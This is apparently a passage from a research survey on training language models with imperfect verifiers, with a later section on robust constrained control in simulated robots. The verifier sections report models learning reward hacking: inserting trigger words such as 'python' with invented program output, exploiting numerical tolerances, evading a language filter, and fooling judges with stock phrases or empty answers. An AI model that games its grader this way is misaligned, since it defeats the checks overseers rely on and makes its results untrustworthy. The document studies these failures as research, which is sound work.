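Another experiment by Lv and colleagues makes the Qwen result less impressive. They rewarded the model for using phrases such as "First I need to", without checking its answers. Its score on MATH-500 peaked at 70.21 per cent, then declined as its reasoning grew so long that it ran out of space before giving an answer. Most of the climb from 5 per cent therefore required no information about which answers were right. Accurate rewards raised the score 5.6 points above what rewarding phrases alone achieved, and flipping 40 per cent of the accurate rewards removed 3.8 of those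 5.6 points, about two thirds.

Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which random rewards, with a J of zero, improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points on MATH-500, while correct rewards improved it by 29.1. According to *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), such gains don't transfer to Llama or OLMo models. One possible reason is that the Qwen model had seen the test problems in training. Given the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem, it could reproduce the rest for 54.6 per cent of them, while Llama could do so for 3.8 per cent. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) instead emphasises the model's existing ability at the task, and finds that both Qwen and Llama can improve with random rewards on tasks they already do well. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but a good score after noisy training is weak evidence that the model learned anything from the rewards.

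### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Rad, Lv and their colleagues flipped rewards at random, regardless of how the model worded its answer. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared such random errors with systematic ones on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where they could track every verdict. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, with 64 new questions per step and four answers to each. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B got 20.6 per cent right and OLMo3-7B got 16.2 per cent, at the sampling settings used in training. The table gives the models' accuracy on new questions after training.

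| Error added to the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers less than 10 per cent off | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
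| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Training with a verifier that accepted half of all wrong answers at random lowered the Qwen model's score by 3.4 points. A verifier that accepted wrong answers only if they contained "python" eliminated nearly all of the score, although its false-positive rate was very low at the start of training.

The trigger word always earned the reward, whereas an honest attempt at the start succeeded only about one time in five. Models trained on "Certainly" opened with the word and then mostly did the arithmetic properly, but those trained on "python" wrote something that looked like a program, followed by an invented output. For example, one of them answered −33.054 for the sum above, which comes to 79.637.

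Once every answer contains the trigger, all answers score 1, every advantage is zero, and training stalls. With "Certainly", this happens while the model is still making frequent mistakes. When Egashira and colleagues gave that Qwen model 16 attempts at each question, it got at least one right for 90.0 per cent of questions, compared with 91.0 per cent for the model trained with the reliable verifier. It could still do the arithmetic, but its reliability had stopped improving. With "python", including the trigger itself ruins the arithmetic, so accuracy collapses.

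No one could predict any of this from J at the start of training. J is 0.98 when 2 per cent of wrong answers contain the trigger, but it has fallen to zero by the time they all do.

The trigger also has to earn reward reliably for models to exploit it. When the verifier accepted "python" answers only half the time, the models didn't exploit it and learned almost normally. This is probably because doing the sums earns more reward than the trigger once the model gets more than half of them right, whereas it can never earn more than a trigger that always works. At an acceptance rate of 80 per cent, the Qwen model began to collapse but started to recover after about 100 steps.

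### Why some triggers are worse than others

To explain the difference between "Certainly" and "python", Egashira and colleagues ask whether answers that contain the trigger tend to be right. They calculate each answer's advantage from the reliable verifier, written A*, and average it over the set S of answers that contain the trigger t:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|} \sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i).$$

The conditional advantage of a phrase is the average advantage of the answers that contain it. If two of four answers are right, the right ones have an advantage of 1 and the wrong ones −1. A phrase that appears in one right answer and both wrong ones then has a conditional advantage of (1 − 1 − 1)/3, or about −0.33.

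They then trained OLMo3-7B about 60 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Every phrase appeared in between 5 and 15 per cent of the model's answers before training. Four of the runs show the pattern:

| Trigger phrase | Frequency at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
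| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |

The model trained on "reason step by" kept repeating its instructions instead of answering. "Let me verify" was about equally bad for accuracy but half as common, and it disappeared before it became a habit. The two phrases with a positive conditional advantage appear naturally in correct working, so training makes them more common along with the right answers, until every answer contains them and learning stalls.

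The same verifier can also be dangerous for one model and safe for another. Egashira and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions. It never wrote "python", so it never discovered the reward, and it learned normally.

The conditional advantage is more useful for explaining a failure than for anticipating one, because a designer can't compute it for a trigger she doesn't know about. She could still look for features shared by the wrong answers her verifier accepts, and check whether work with those features is usually bad.

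### Near misses and wrong rejections

Models can also exploit a verifier that has no trigger word but accepts answers within a numerical tolerance of the right one. Models trained with this verifier learned to give approximately right answers. Its false-positive rate rose to nearly 100 per cent by about step 50, and almost every answer then scored 1.

Egashira and colleagues then made the verifier stricter by accepting only half of the original range, either above or below the true answer. This reduced the initial false-positive rate but led to worse results, especially for OLMo, so comparing the two verifiers by error rate would favor the worse one. Suppose the true answer is 100. If the verifier accepts anything from 90 to 110, an uncertain model's best guess is 100. If it accepts only 100 to 110, the safest guess is 105, so the model learns to overestimate.

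Systematic false negatives usually do much less harm, because the model can learn to write correct answers in a form that the verifier accepts. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English, which at first was nearly every answer. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to confuse the language detector by repeating words. Both models then improved at arithmetic, though with a long delay.

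One exception is a verifier that rejects everything in some subject, because the model can't avoid the error and so can't learn that subject. Errors can also interact. When a verifier rejected English and accepted "Certainly", Qwen was only delayed, because it was writing in Chinese and didn't use the English word, but OLMo collapsed completely.

It therefore makes sense to treat wrong acceptances as adversarial and most wrong rejections as random, even when both come from the same verifier.

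### Is noisy data harmless or destructive?

Two papers from 2026 have titles that seem to contradict each other. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on basic Python problems with three unit tests each. On a random share of occasions they inverted every test result for every answer in the group, and they drew again each time the problem came up. With 20 per cent of groups inverted, the average score was within 1 point of the score without noise, and with 30 per cent it was about 2 points lower. (There were only 90 problems in the evaluation, and at 20 per cent the confidence interval allows a loss of 2.9 points.)

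In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) replaced the answer key with wrong answers that the model had produced. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 8.5 to 10 points lower on several mathematics tests than with the correct key. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

The two kinds of error have very different effects. Inverting a whole group reverses every advantage exactly. If this happens with probability p, the expected advantage is

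$$(1-p)A - pA = (1-2p)A.$$

With 20 per cent of groups inverted, this is 0.6A. The average signal is weaker but still has the correct sign on every question, because a problem whose rewards are inverted on one visit will probably have correct rewards on the next.

A wrong answer key makes the same mistake every time its question comes up in training. It rejects every right answer, so FN is 1 and J is −FP. If the wrong key matches 40 per cent of the model's wrong answers, J is −0.4, and training reinforces a mistake that the model already makes. If half the questions have such keys and the rest have correct ones, the average J is 0.3. That average suggests a usable verifier, even though training on half the questions pushes the model in the wrong direction. The mistakes are also easy to learn. Zhu and Kang's model earned 149 per cent more reward from the wrong keys than from the right ones.

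*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* observes that the effect of a wrong answer key depends on whether the model can produce the wrong answer. If the model never gives that answer, every attempt scores zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) used the model's most common wrong answer as the key, which is the worst choice because it rewards the model's errors most often. Qwen models could still improve on new questions when nearly all the keys were wrong, whereas Llama models tended to earn high rewards in training and do poorly on new questions.

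Zhu and Kang call earlier claims of robustness invalid because at least 16 per cent of the supposedly wrong answer keys in a widely used dataset were right. This is a fair criticism of studies that used that dataset, but it doesn't apply to Lv and colleagues, who flipped rewards at random at a rate they chose. Zhu and Kang's stronger objection to that study is that rule-based verifiers don't make errors at random.

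They also tested human errors, using 600 examples from a dataset that pairs plain-English questions with database queries. They found mistakes in 372 of the examples. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original examples than on the corrected ones.

Even when errors occur at the same rate and are drawn afresh each time, their grouping affects the outcome. Plesner and colleagues inverted the results of either whole groups of answers or individual answers, both at a rate of 10 per cent. The best score was 0.891 with whole groups inverted and 0.864 with individual answers inverted, compared with 0.900 without errors. Inverting one answer's result changes its rank relative to the others in its group, whereas inverting all the results reverses the whole ranking. The 0.864 figure comes from only two runs.

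### What real verifiers get wrong

Gupta and Joshi find that the direction of a verifier's errors depends on what it checks and who built it. Programs that compare a mathematical answer with a key mostly err by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected form. At least 99 per cent of the answers they accept are correct, but they accept only 86 to 93 per cent of correct answers on average, and 35 to 58 per cent in general science. Unit tests more often accept wrong programs, because a few tests can't cover every case.

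Language models used as judges tend to accept too many wrong answers. In one comparison on MATH-500, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4 per cent of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, for a J of about 0.90. A language-model verifier rejected 16.2 per cent of right answers and accepted 33.6 per cent of wrong ones, for a J of 0.50. If its errors were random, the language-model verifier would only slow training down.

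Reward errors in language-model training are often systematic. In one study, a model trained against a judge that overrated answers with stock opening phrases began producing one such phrase in 94 per cent of its outputs. In another, 5 out of 10 training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly because the model learned to give empty answers, which the judge accepted. Adding more judges may not help much, since nine leading models made such similar errors that their combined votes were only about as informative as two independent votes.

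False positives that occur naturally in a reward aren't always exploitable. One study trained a model on programming problems whose tests let some wrong programs through. This inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on other problems by only 0.20. The share of wrong programs that passed didn't grow over 800 steps, so the model apparently hadn't learned to exploit the tests.

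A verifier can also accept a larger share of wrong answers as the model it checks improves. One verifier, which had no answer key, accepted 32 per cent of wrong answers from a weak model and 83 per cent from a strong one, presumably because the strong model's mistakes were more convincing. The comparison didn't involve reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show how fast that share would rise during training.

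### Correcting the noise

If the errors are random and the designer knows their rates, she can remove the bias by replacing each reward r with

$$\hat r = \frac{r - \text{FP}}{J}.$$

With a false-positive rate of 0.1 and a false-negative rate of 0.2, the corrected reward is 1.29 for an accepted answer and −0.14 for a rejected one. Right answers then receive 1 on average and wrong answers receive 0, as they would if the checker made no errors. The correction magnifies the remaining noise more when J, which is 1 minus the two error rates (0.7 here), is smaller.

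GRPO's normalisation would cancel this correction, because subtracting one constant from every reward and dividing by another leaves the advantages unchanged. Methods that correct for noise therefore apply the correction after normalising. *Noise-corrected GRPO*, for example, models the errors as independent random flips and estimates how often they occur. Gupta and Joshi report that such methods gain 1.2 to 6.7 points with real verifiers and reward models.

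The correction gives every accepted answer the same value, so a wrong answer that contains a trigger counts as much as a right one. It doesn't fix wrong answer keys either. Zhu and Kang gave one method the true error rates, which a designer wouldn't normally know, and it still did no better than ordinary GRPO. Four other improved algorithms also failed to make up for the wrong keys. According to Gupta and Joshi, only checking and correcting the keys has helped.

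### Better judges and occasional checks

Another option is to train the judge to resist the tricks that fool it. In one study in the survey, this cut the average number of wrong acceptances per training run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge. But a new search found other tricks that fooled the improved judges 9 to 31 per cent of the time. One would expect this if the model behaves like an adversary, since fixing known weaknesses doesn't remove the incentive to find new ones.

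A more accurate verifier doesn't necessarily produce a much better model. One verifier was far more accurate than a standard rule-based checker on a fixed set of answers, but using it for rewards raised the trained model's score by only 0.8 points.

Egashira and colleagues tried switching to the reliable verifier for some of the training steps. When they used it once every 10 steps, training that would otherwise have plateaued was only delayed. With the "python" trigger, using it once every 10 steps only slowed the collapse, and preventing the collapse required using it every 2 steps.

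In most cases the models kept using the trigger. All their answers then scored 1 on the faulty steps, so they learned only from the reliable ones. A designer who uses this method can expect the finished model to keep using the trigger. The cost also depends on which problem she has. If a reliable check costs 50 times as much as a cheap one, the average check costs 5.9 times as much as a cheap one when the reliable check is used every 10 steps, and 25.5 times as much when it is used every 2 steps.

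### Measuring errors during training

A designer can tell which problem she has only by checking the verifier on the answers the model currently produces. In the arithmetic experiment, the tolerant verifier would have looked much better in a check before training than in one at step 50. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting both error rates at the start and end of training, testing false positives and false negatives separately, and tracking a trusted measure of performance alongside the training reward. They also suggest training with random rewards and with rewards for format alone, to see how much of the improvement requires a verifier.

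The false-positive rate is more useful here than precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, because precision changes with the model's ability. Suppose a verifier accepts all right answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones. Its precision is 71 per cent if the model gets 20 per cent of answers right, and 99 per cent if the model gets 90 per cent right. This problem affects Plesner and colleagues' comparison of two language-model judges. Training with the smaller judge gave a best score of 0.704, compared with 0.871 for the larger one. The smaller judge also had lower precision, but each judge was marking the answers of the model it had trained, so part of the difference in precision could be a result of the worse training rather than its cause.

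Nearly all of this evidence comes from a narrow range of models and tasks. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. Most tasks were mathematical, and few models had more than 32 billion parameters. Egashira and colleagues found the same pattern of delays, plateaus and collapses in a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, but they chose the triggers themselves and tested them only on arithmetic. As of September 2026, the survey had found no training studies of verifier errors in long agent tasks, where a model may also be able to read or change the program that grades it.

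## In control tasks, is it better to protect the reward, the constraint or both?

For systems that act over many steps, the best-controlled evidence comes from simulated robots, because a researcher can lengthen a robot's leg by a known amount and measure the effects on reward and constraint cost separately. In these experiments, the dynamics are uncertain, and the designer chooses whether the algorithm assumes the worst case when it estimates future reward, future constraint cost, or both.

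### Four versions of one algorithm

*Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues, 2020) made an early direct comparison on six tasks. A cart swings a pole upright in three tasks, a two-legged figure walks in two, and a four-legged robot walks in one. Each task limits one quantity, such as joint speed, and has one physical property that may change, such as the pole's mass.

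During training, the agent always acts in the standard simulator. After each action, the algorithm also computes where that action would have led in three versions of the robot, the standard one and two altered ones. With V for estimated future reward, C for estimated future cost and s′ᵢ for the next state in version i, an agent that protects both parts learns from the value

$$r + \gamma \min_i V(s'_i) - \lambda \left[ c + \gamma \max_i C(s'_i) \right].$$

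This algorithm applies the robust Bellman update separately to reward and cost, using only three candidate dynamics. It leaves one part unprotected by using the standard robot's next state for that part.

Suppose the standard robot has an estimated future reward of 8 and an estimated future cost of 1, while the other two versions have rewards of 6 and 3 and costs of 4 and 2, respectively. An unprotected agent uses the standard robot's values, 8 and 1. Protecting the reward replaces the 8 with the lowest reward, 3. Protecting the constraint replaces the 1 with the highest cost, 4. Protecting both makes the agent use 3 and 4, a combination worse than any of the three versions presents.

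Each trained agent then faced nine or ten versions of the robot that it hadn't trained on. The table averages over these versions, the six tasks and five training runs. The highest possible return is 1,000, and the overshoot is how far the average cost exceeds the limit. D4PG and DMPO are training algorithms for continuous movement.

| Protected part | Return, D4PG | Overshoot, D4PG | Return, DMPO | Overshoot, DMPO |
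|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 673 | 0.18 | 599 | 0.19 |
| Reward only | 708 | 0.17 | 686 | 0.19 |
| Constraint only | 684 | 0.11 | 674 | 0.12 |
| Both | 734 | 0.10 | 752 | 0.10 |

Protecting the reward alone barely changed the overshoot, while protecting the constraint alone cut it by about 40 per cent. The reason is probably the weight λ, which rises while the estimated cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. If the algorithm estimates cost only for the standard robot, the agent soon meets the limit there and λ drops to zero, as Mankowitz and colleagues observed in one of the walking tasks. The constraint then no longer affects training, even if the algorithm protects the reward.

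In other experiments, protecting the reward also didn't ensure that the constraint was met. In *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, a method that protected only the reward got the highest score on a simulated running robot but exceeded its energy limit. Sun, He and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch*, had the same result in a gambling problem and a frozen-lake puzzle, though their reward-only method ignored the constraint altogether. In a third problem, where the constraint was easy to meet, every method satisfied it.

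Protecting both the reward and the constraint raised the average return more than protecting either alone. With D4PG, protecting the reward added 35 points, protecting the constraint added 11, and protecting both added 61. With DMPO, the gains were 87, 75 and 154. Caution usually lowers the average return, but these returns come from altered robots, which the protection was designed for. The two kinds of protection also didn't conflict as they did in the four-plan example.

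If a designer could protect only one part, her choice would depend on how heavily she penalises constraint violations. The paper's combined score subtracts 1,000 points per unit of overshoot, which favours protecting the constraint. Protecting the reward would score higher if the penalty were less than about 390 points per unit with D4PG, or 180 with DMPO.

### How far to trust the comparison

The error bars are wide. With D4PG, protecting both the reward and the constraint gives a return of 734 ± 78 and protecting neither gives 673 ± 93, so the ranges overlap. With DMPO, those two ranges don't overlap (752 ± 57 and 599 ± 73), but the range for protecting both overlaps with the range for protecting only the constraint. The benefit of protecting the reward as well as the constraint is therefore less certain than the table suggests.

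The researchers also picked the perturbations by hand. Of the 55 test versions, 39 lie outside the range used in training, which makes the test demanding. But 54 of the 55 change the robot in the same direction as the training versions did. For example, agents trained with longer torsos were tested on even longer ones, never on shorter ones. A designer who guessed the direction wrong might see much less benefit.

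Even the best agents exceeded their limits. Five of the six tasks have a limit of 0.1 or 0.115, so an average overshoot of 0.10 is about as large as the limit. In the walking task with altered thighs, however, agents with a protected constraint stayed far below the limit, which may have reduced their reward.

Mankowitz and colleagues also tried soft robustness for the reward, averaging over the three versions instead of taking the worst, while still protecting the constraint. With D4PG, this gave a return of 723 and an overshoot of 0.12, close to the results with full protection, but performance fell when the perturbations were large.

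*Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2019), an earlier study without constraints, found the same weakness and tested some other explanations for the benefits of worst-case training. Giving the unprotected agent three times as many episodes didn't help. Training it in all three versions and averaging the errors, a form of domain randomisation, also left it well behind the worst-case agent on the two tasks where the researchers tried this. The choice of training versions did matter. When the test pendulums were 1.5 to 1.7 metres long, a worst-case agent did better as the longest pendulum in its training set got closer to those lengths.

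### A comparison with different winners

*Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Bossens, 2023) compared similar options in a stock-keeping problem and two small grid worlds. In one option, a single adversary minimises reward minus λ times cost, instead of choosing separate worst cases for reward and cost. In the three-robot example with λ = 1, reward minus cost is 7, 2 and 1 for the three robots, so this adversary picks the third and the agent learns from a value of 1. Separate worst cases combine the lowest reward, 3, with the highest cost, 4, to give −1, a value none of the robots would produce.

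The table gives the average return minus 500 times the overshoot, over 20 training runs. The agents in the "neither" column still had a constraint but no worst case.

| Test | Neither | Reward only | Constraint only | Combined objective | Combined, gradual adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock-keeping | −3,977 | −3,843 | −7,812 | 32 | −3,059 |
| Grid 1, unreliable moves | −134 | −4,826 | −200 | −191 | −77 |
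| Grid 1, shifted moves | −124 | −4,751 | −735 | −274 | −72 |
| Grid 2, unreliable moves | −259 | −276 | −31 | −317 | −48 |
| Grid 2, worst-case moves | −1,682 | −1,825 | −1,259 | −1,451 | −1,437 |

Protecting only the reward was never the best method, and in four of the five tests it did worse than no protection, though its two scores in the first grid have errors of around 4,000. Protecting only the constraint was best in the second grid, where the limit was so tight that one step onto the most dangerous kind of square exceeded it. In the first grid with unreliable moves, the same method scored exactly −200 because its agents stayed off the costly squares but never found the goal in the 200 steps available.

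The unprotected agents came second in both tests of the first grid, ahead of all three methods that computed the worst case afresh during training. Bossens attributes those methods' difficulties there to their learning paths that avoid the costly squares but get no closer to the goal. The gradual adversary, which starts from the estimated dynamics and makes them harder step by step, finished first or second in every test. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that too strong an adversary can make the task unsolvable, so the agent learns nothing, while too weak an adversary produces little robustness. Worst-case training may therefore do poorly because of the training procedure, even if the designer protected the right component.

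### Protecting only the constraint on real robots

Most robot developers use domain randomisation, which trains an agent in many simulators with randomly chosen physical properties and averages the results. Averaging can hide a constraint violation. Suppose the limit is 5 and the policy's constraint value is 2 in nine simulators and 12 in the tenth. The average is 3, so the policy passes, but it may exceed the limit on the real robot if the robot behaves like the tenth simulator.

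As, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *SPiDR*, keep the average for the reward but make the cost pessimistic. At every step, they run the same action in several simulators and add a penalty to the cost:

$$\tilde{c}(s,a) = c(s,a) + k \, v(s,a).$$

Here v is the variance of the predicted next states, and the designer sets k. The penalty leads the robot to avoid movements for which the simulators predict different outcomes, such as those that might make it stumble. If the penalty is large enough to cover the gap between simulation and reality, a policy that meets the limit in training also meets it in the real world.

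On two real robots, this method kept to the limits without training on the hardware, and it performed the tasks as well as or better than ordinary domain randomisation. This is good evidence that a designer can sometimes protect the constraint alone without losing much reward. As and colleagues acknowledge that a robot may avoid movements that would increase its reward and are safe in reality but uncertain in simulation. The penalty also can't detect an error that all the simulators share, because they would then agree on the wrong prediction.

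The benefit of cautious training may not show until conditions change. In a single simulated running task in *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent trained on disturbed dynamics earned less reward during training than its rivals, and all the agents were safe at that stage. When tested with somewhat weaker disturbances than it had trained on, it kept its highest cost below the limit and earned the most reward.

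### Does protection carry over to other disturbances?

Designers would like one defence that also covers failures in a robot's sensors and motors. Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) built *Robust Gymnasium*, a benchmark of more than 60 tasks that can disturb what the agent observes (including its rewards and costs), its actions, or the environment. They argue that robust policies remain vulnerable partly because designers prepare them for only one type of disturbance.

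Their experiments apply a disturbance either in both training and testing or in testing alone, so they don't directly measure whether protection against one type of disturbance helps with another. The closest comparison comes from two robot-arm tasks in which two features of the scene changed together, such as the distance of a door and the height of its handle. A method designed for such linked changes held up better than one that trains against false observations. This suggests that the defence should match the disturbance, although the methods also differ in other ways.

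Some robustness seems more general. Gu and colleagues added random noise to a walking robot's actions or to the safety cost it observed. One safe-learning algorithm's performance deteriorated quickly, while another performed well under both kinds of noise and even did better with noise than without. But robustness to random noise doesn't guarantee robustness to an adversary. When a language model chose the false observations for a four-legged robot, performance fell further than with uniform noise of the same size range.

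*Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (2025) gives a clearer example of robustness to one kind of change transferring only partly to another. One test replaced each next state with the nearby state that looked worst for the agent. At the strongest setting, the paper's method lost 37.9 per cent of its performance, while two rival methods lost 73.6 and 84.0 per cent. The paper's method adapted less well to changes in the robot's body, which the paper attributes to the lack of such changes in the training data.

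Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, study false observations that build up from one step to the next, and argue that defences designed for separate errors at each step fail against them. Their method uses one defence for the cost and another for the reward. Across four tasks, it reduced the safety cost under attack by a factor of up to about 190, but increased the reward by a factor of at most 1.34.

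### Shifts that nobody designed

In all these simulations, a researcher chose what would change. Evidence on whether worst-case training helps with natural changes comes from outside control, mainly from predictions on tabular data. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined natural shifts in five tabular datasets. An expanded version, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, last revised in August 2025), covers eight datasets, 172 pairs of distributions and 45 methods in 90,000 configurations.

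Robust methods did no better than ordinary training. According to *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023), several earlier studies, mostly of images and text, had found the same for many robust methods.

One likely reason is that researchers have concentrated on shifts in the mix of inputs, as when a bank gets more young applicants. Wang and colleagues found that shifts in the relation between inputs and outcomes were more common, as when applicants with the same details become less likely to repay.

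A worst-case method can do little about the second kind without information about which relation applies. Suppose 90 per cent of applicants with a certain profile repay in one city and 40 per cent in another. Always predicting repayment is right 90 per cent of the time in the first city and 40 per cent in the second. The max-min rule is to toss a fair coin, which is right half the time in both cities. That is 40 percentage points worse in the first city and 10 better in the second. A few repayment records from the second city would be more useful, since predicting default there is right 60 per cent of the time.

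Model type and tuning also affected performance more than the shape or radius of the uncertainty set did. This doesn't contradict the robot experiments. The dynamics (the relation between an action and its outcome) changed there too, but the researchers knew which physical property would vary, and usually in which direction, so they could build the uncertainty set around it.
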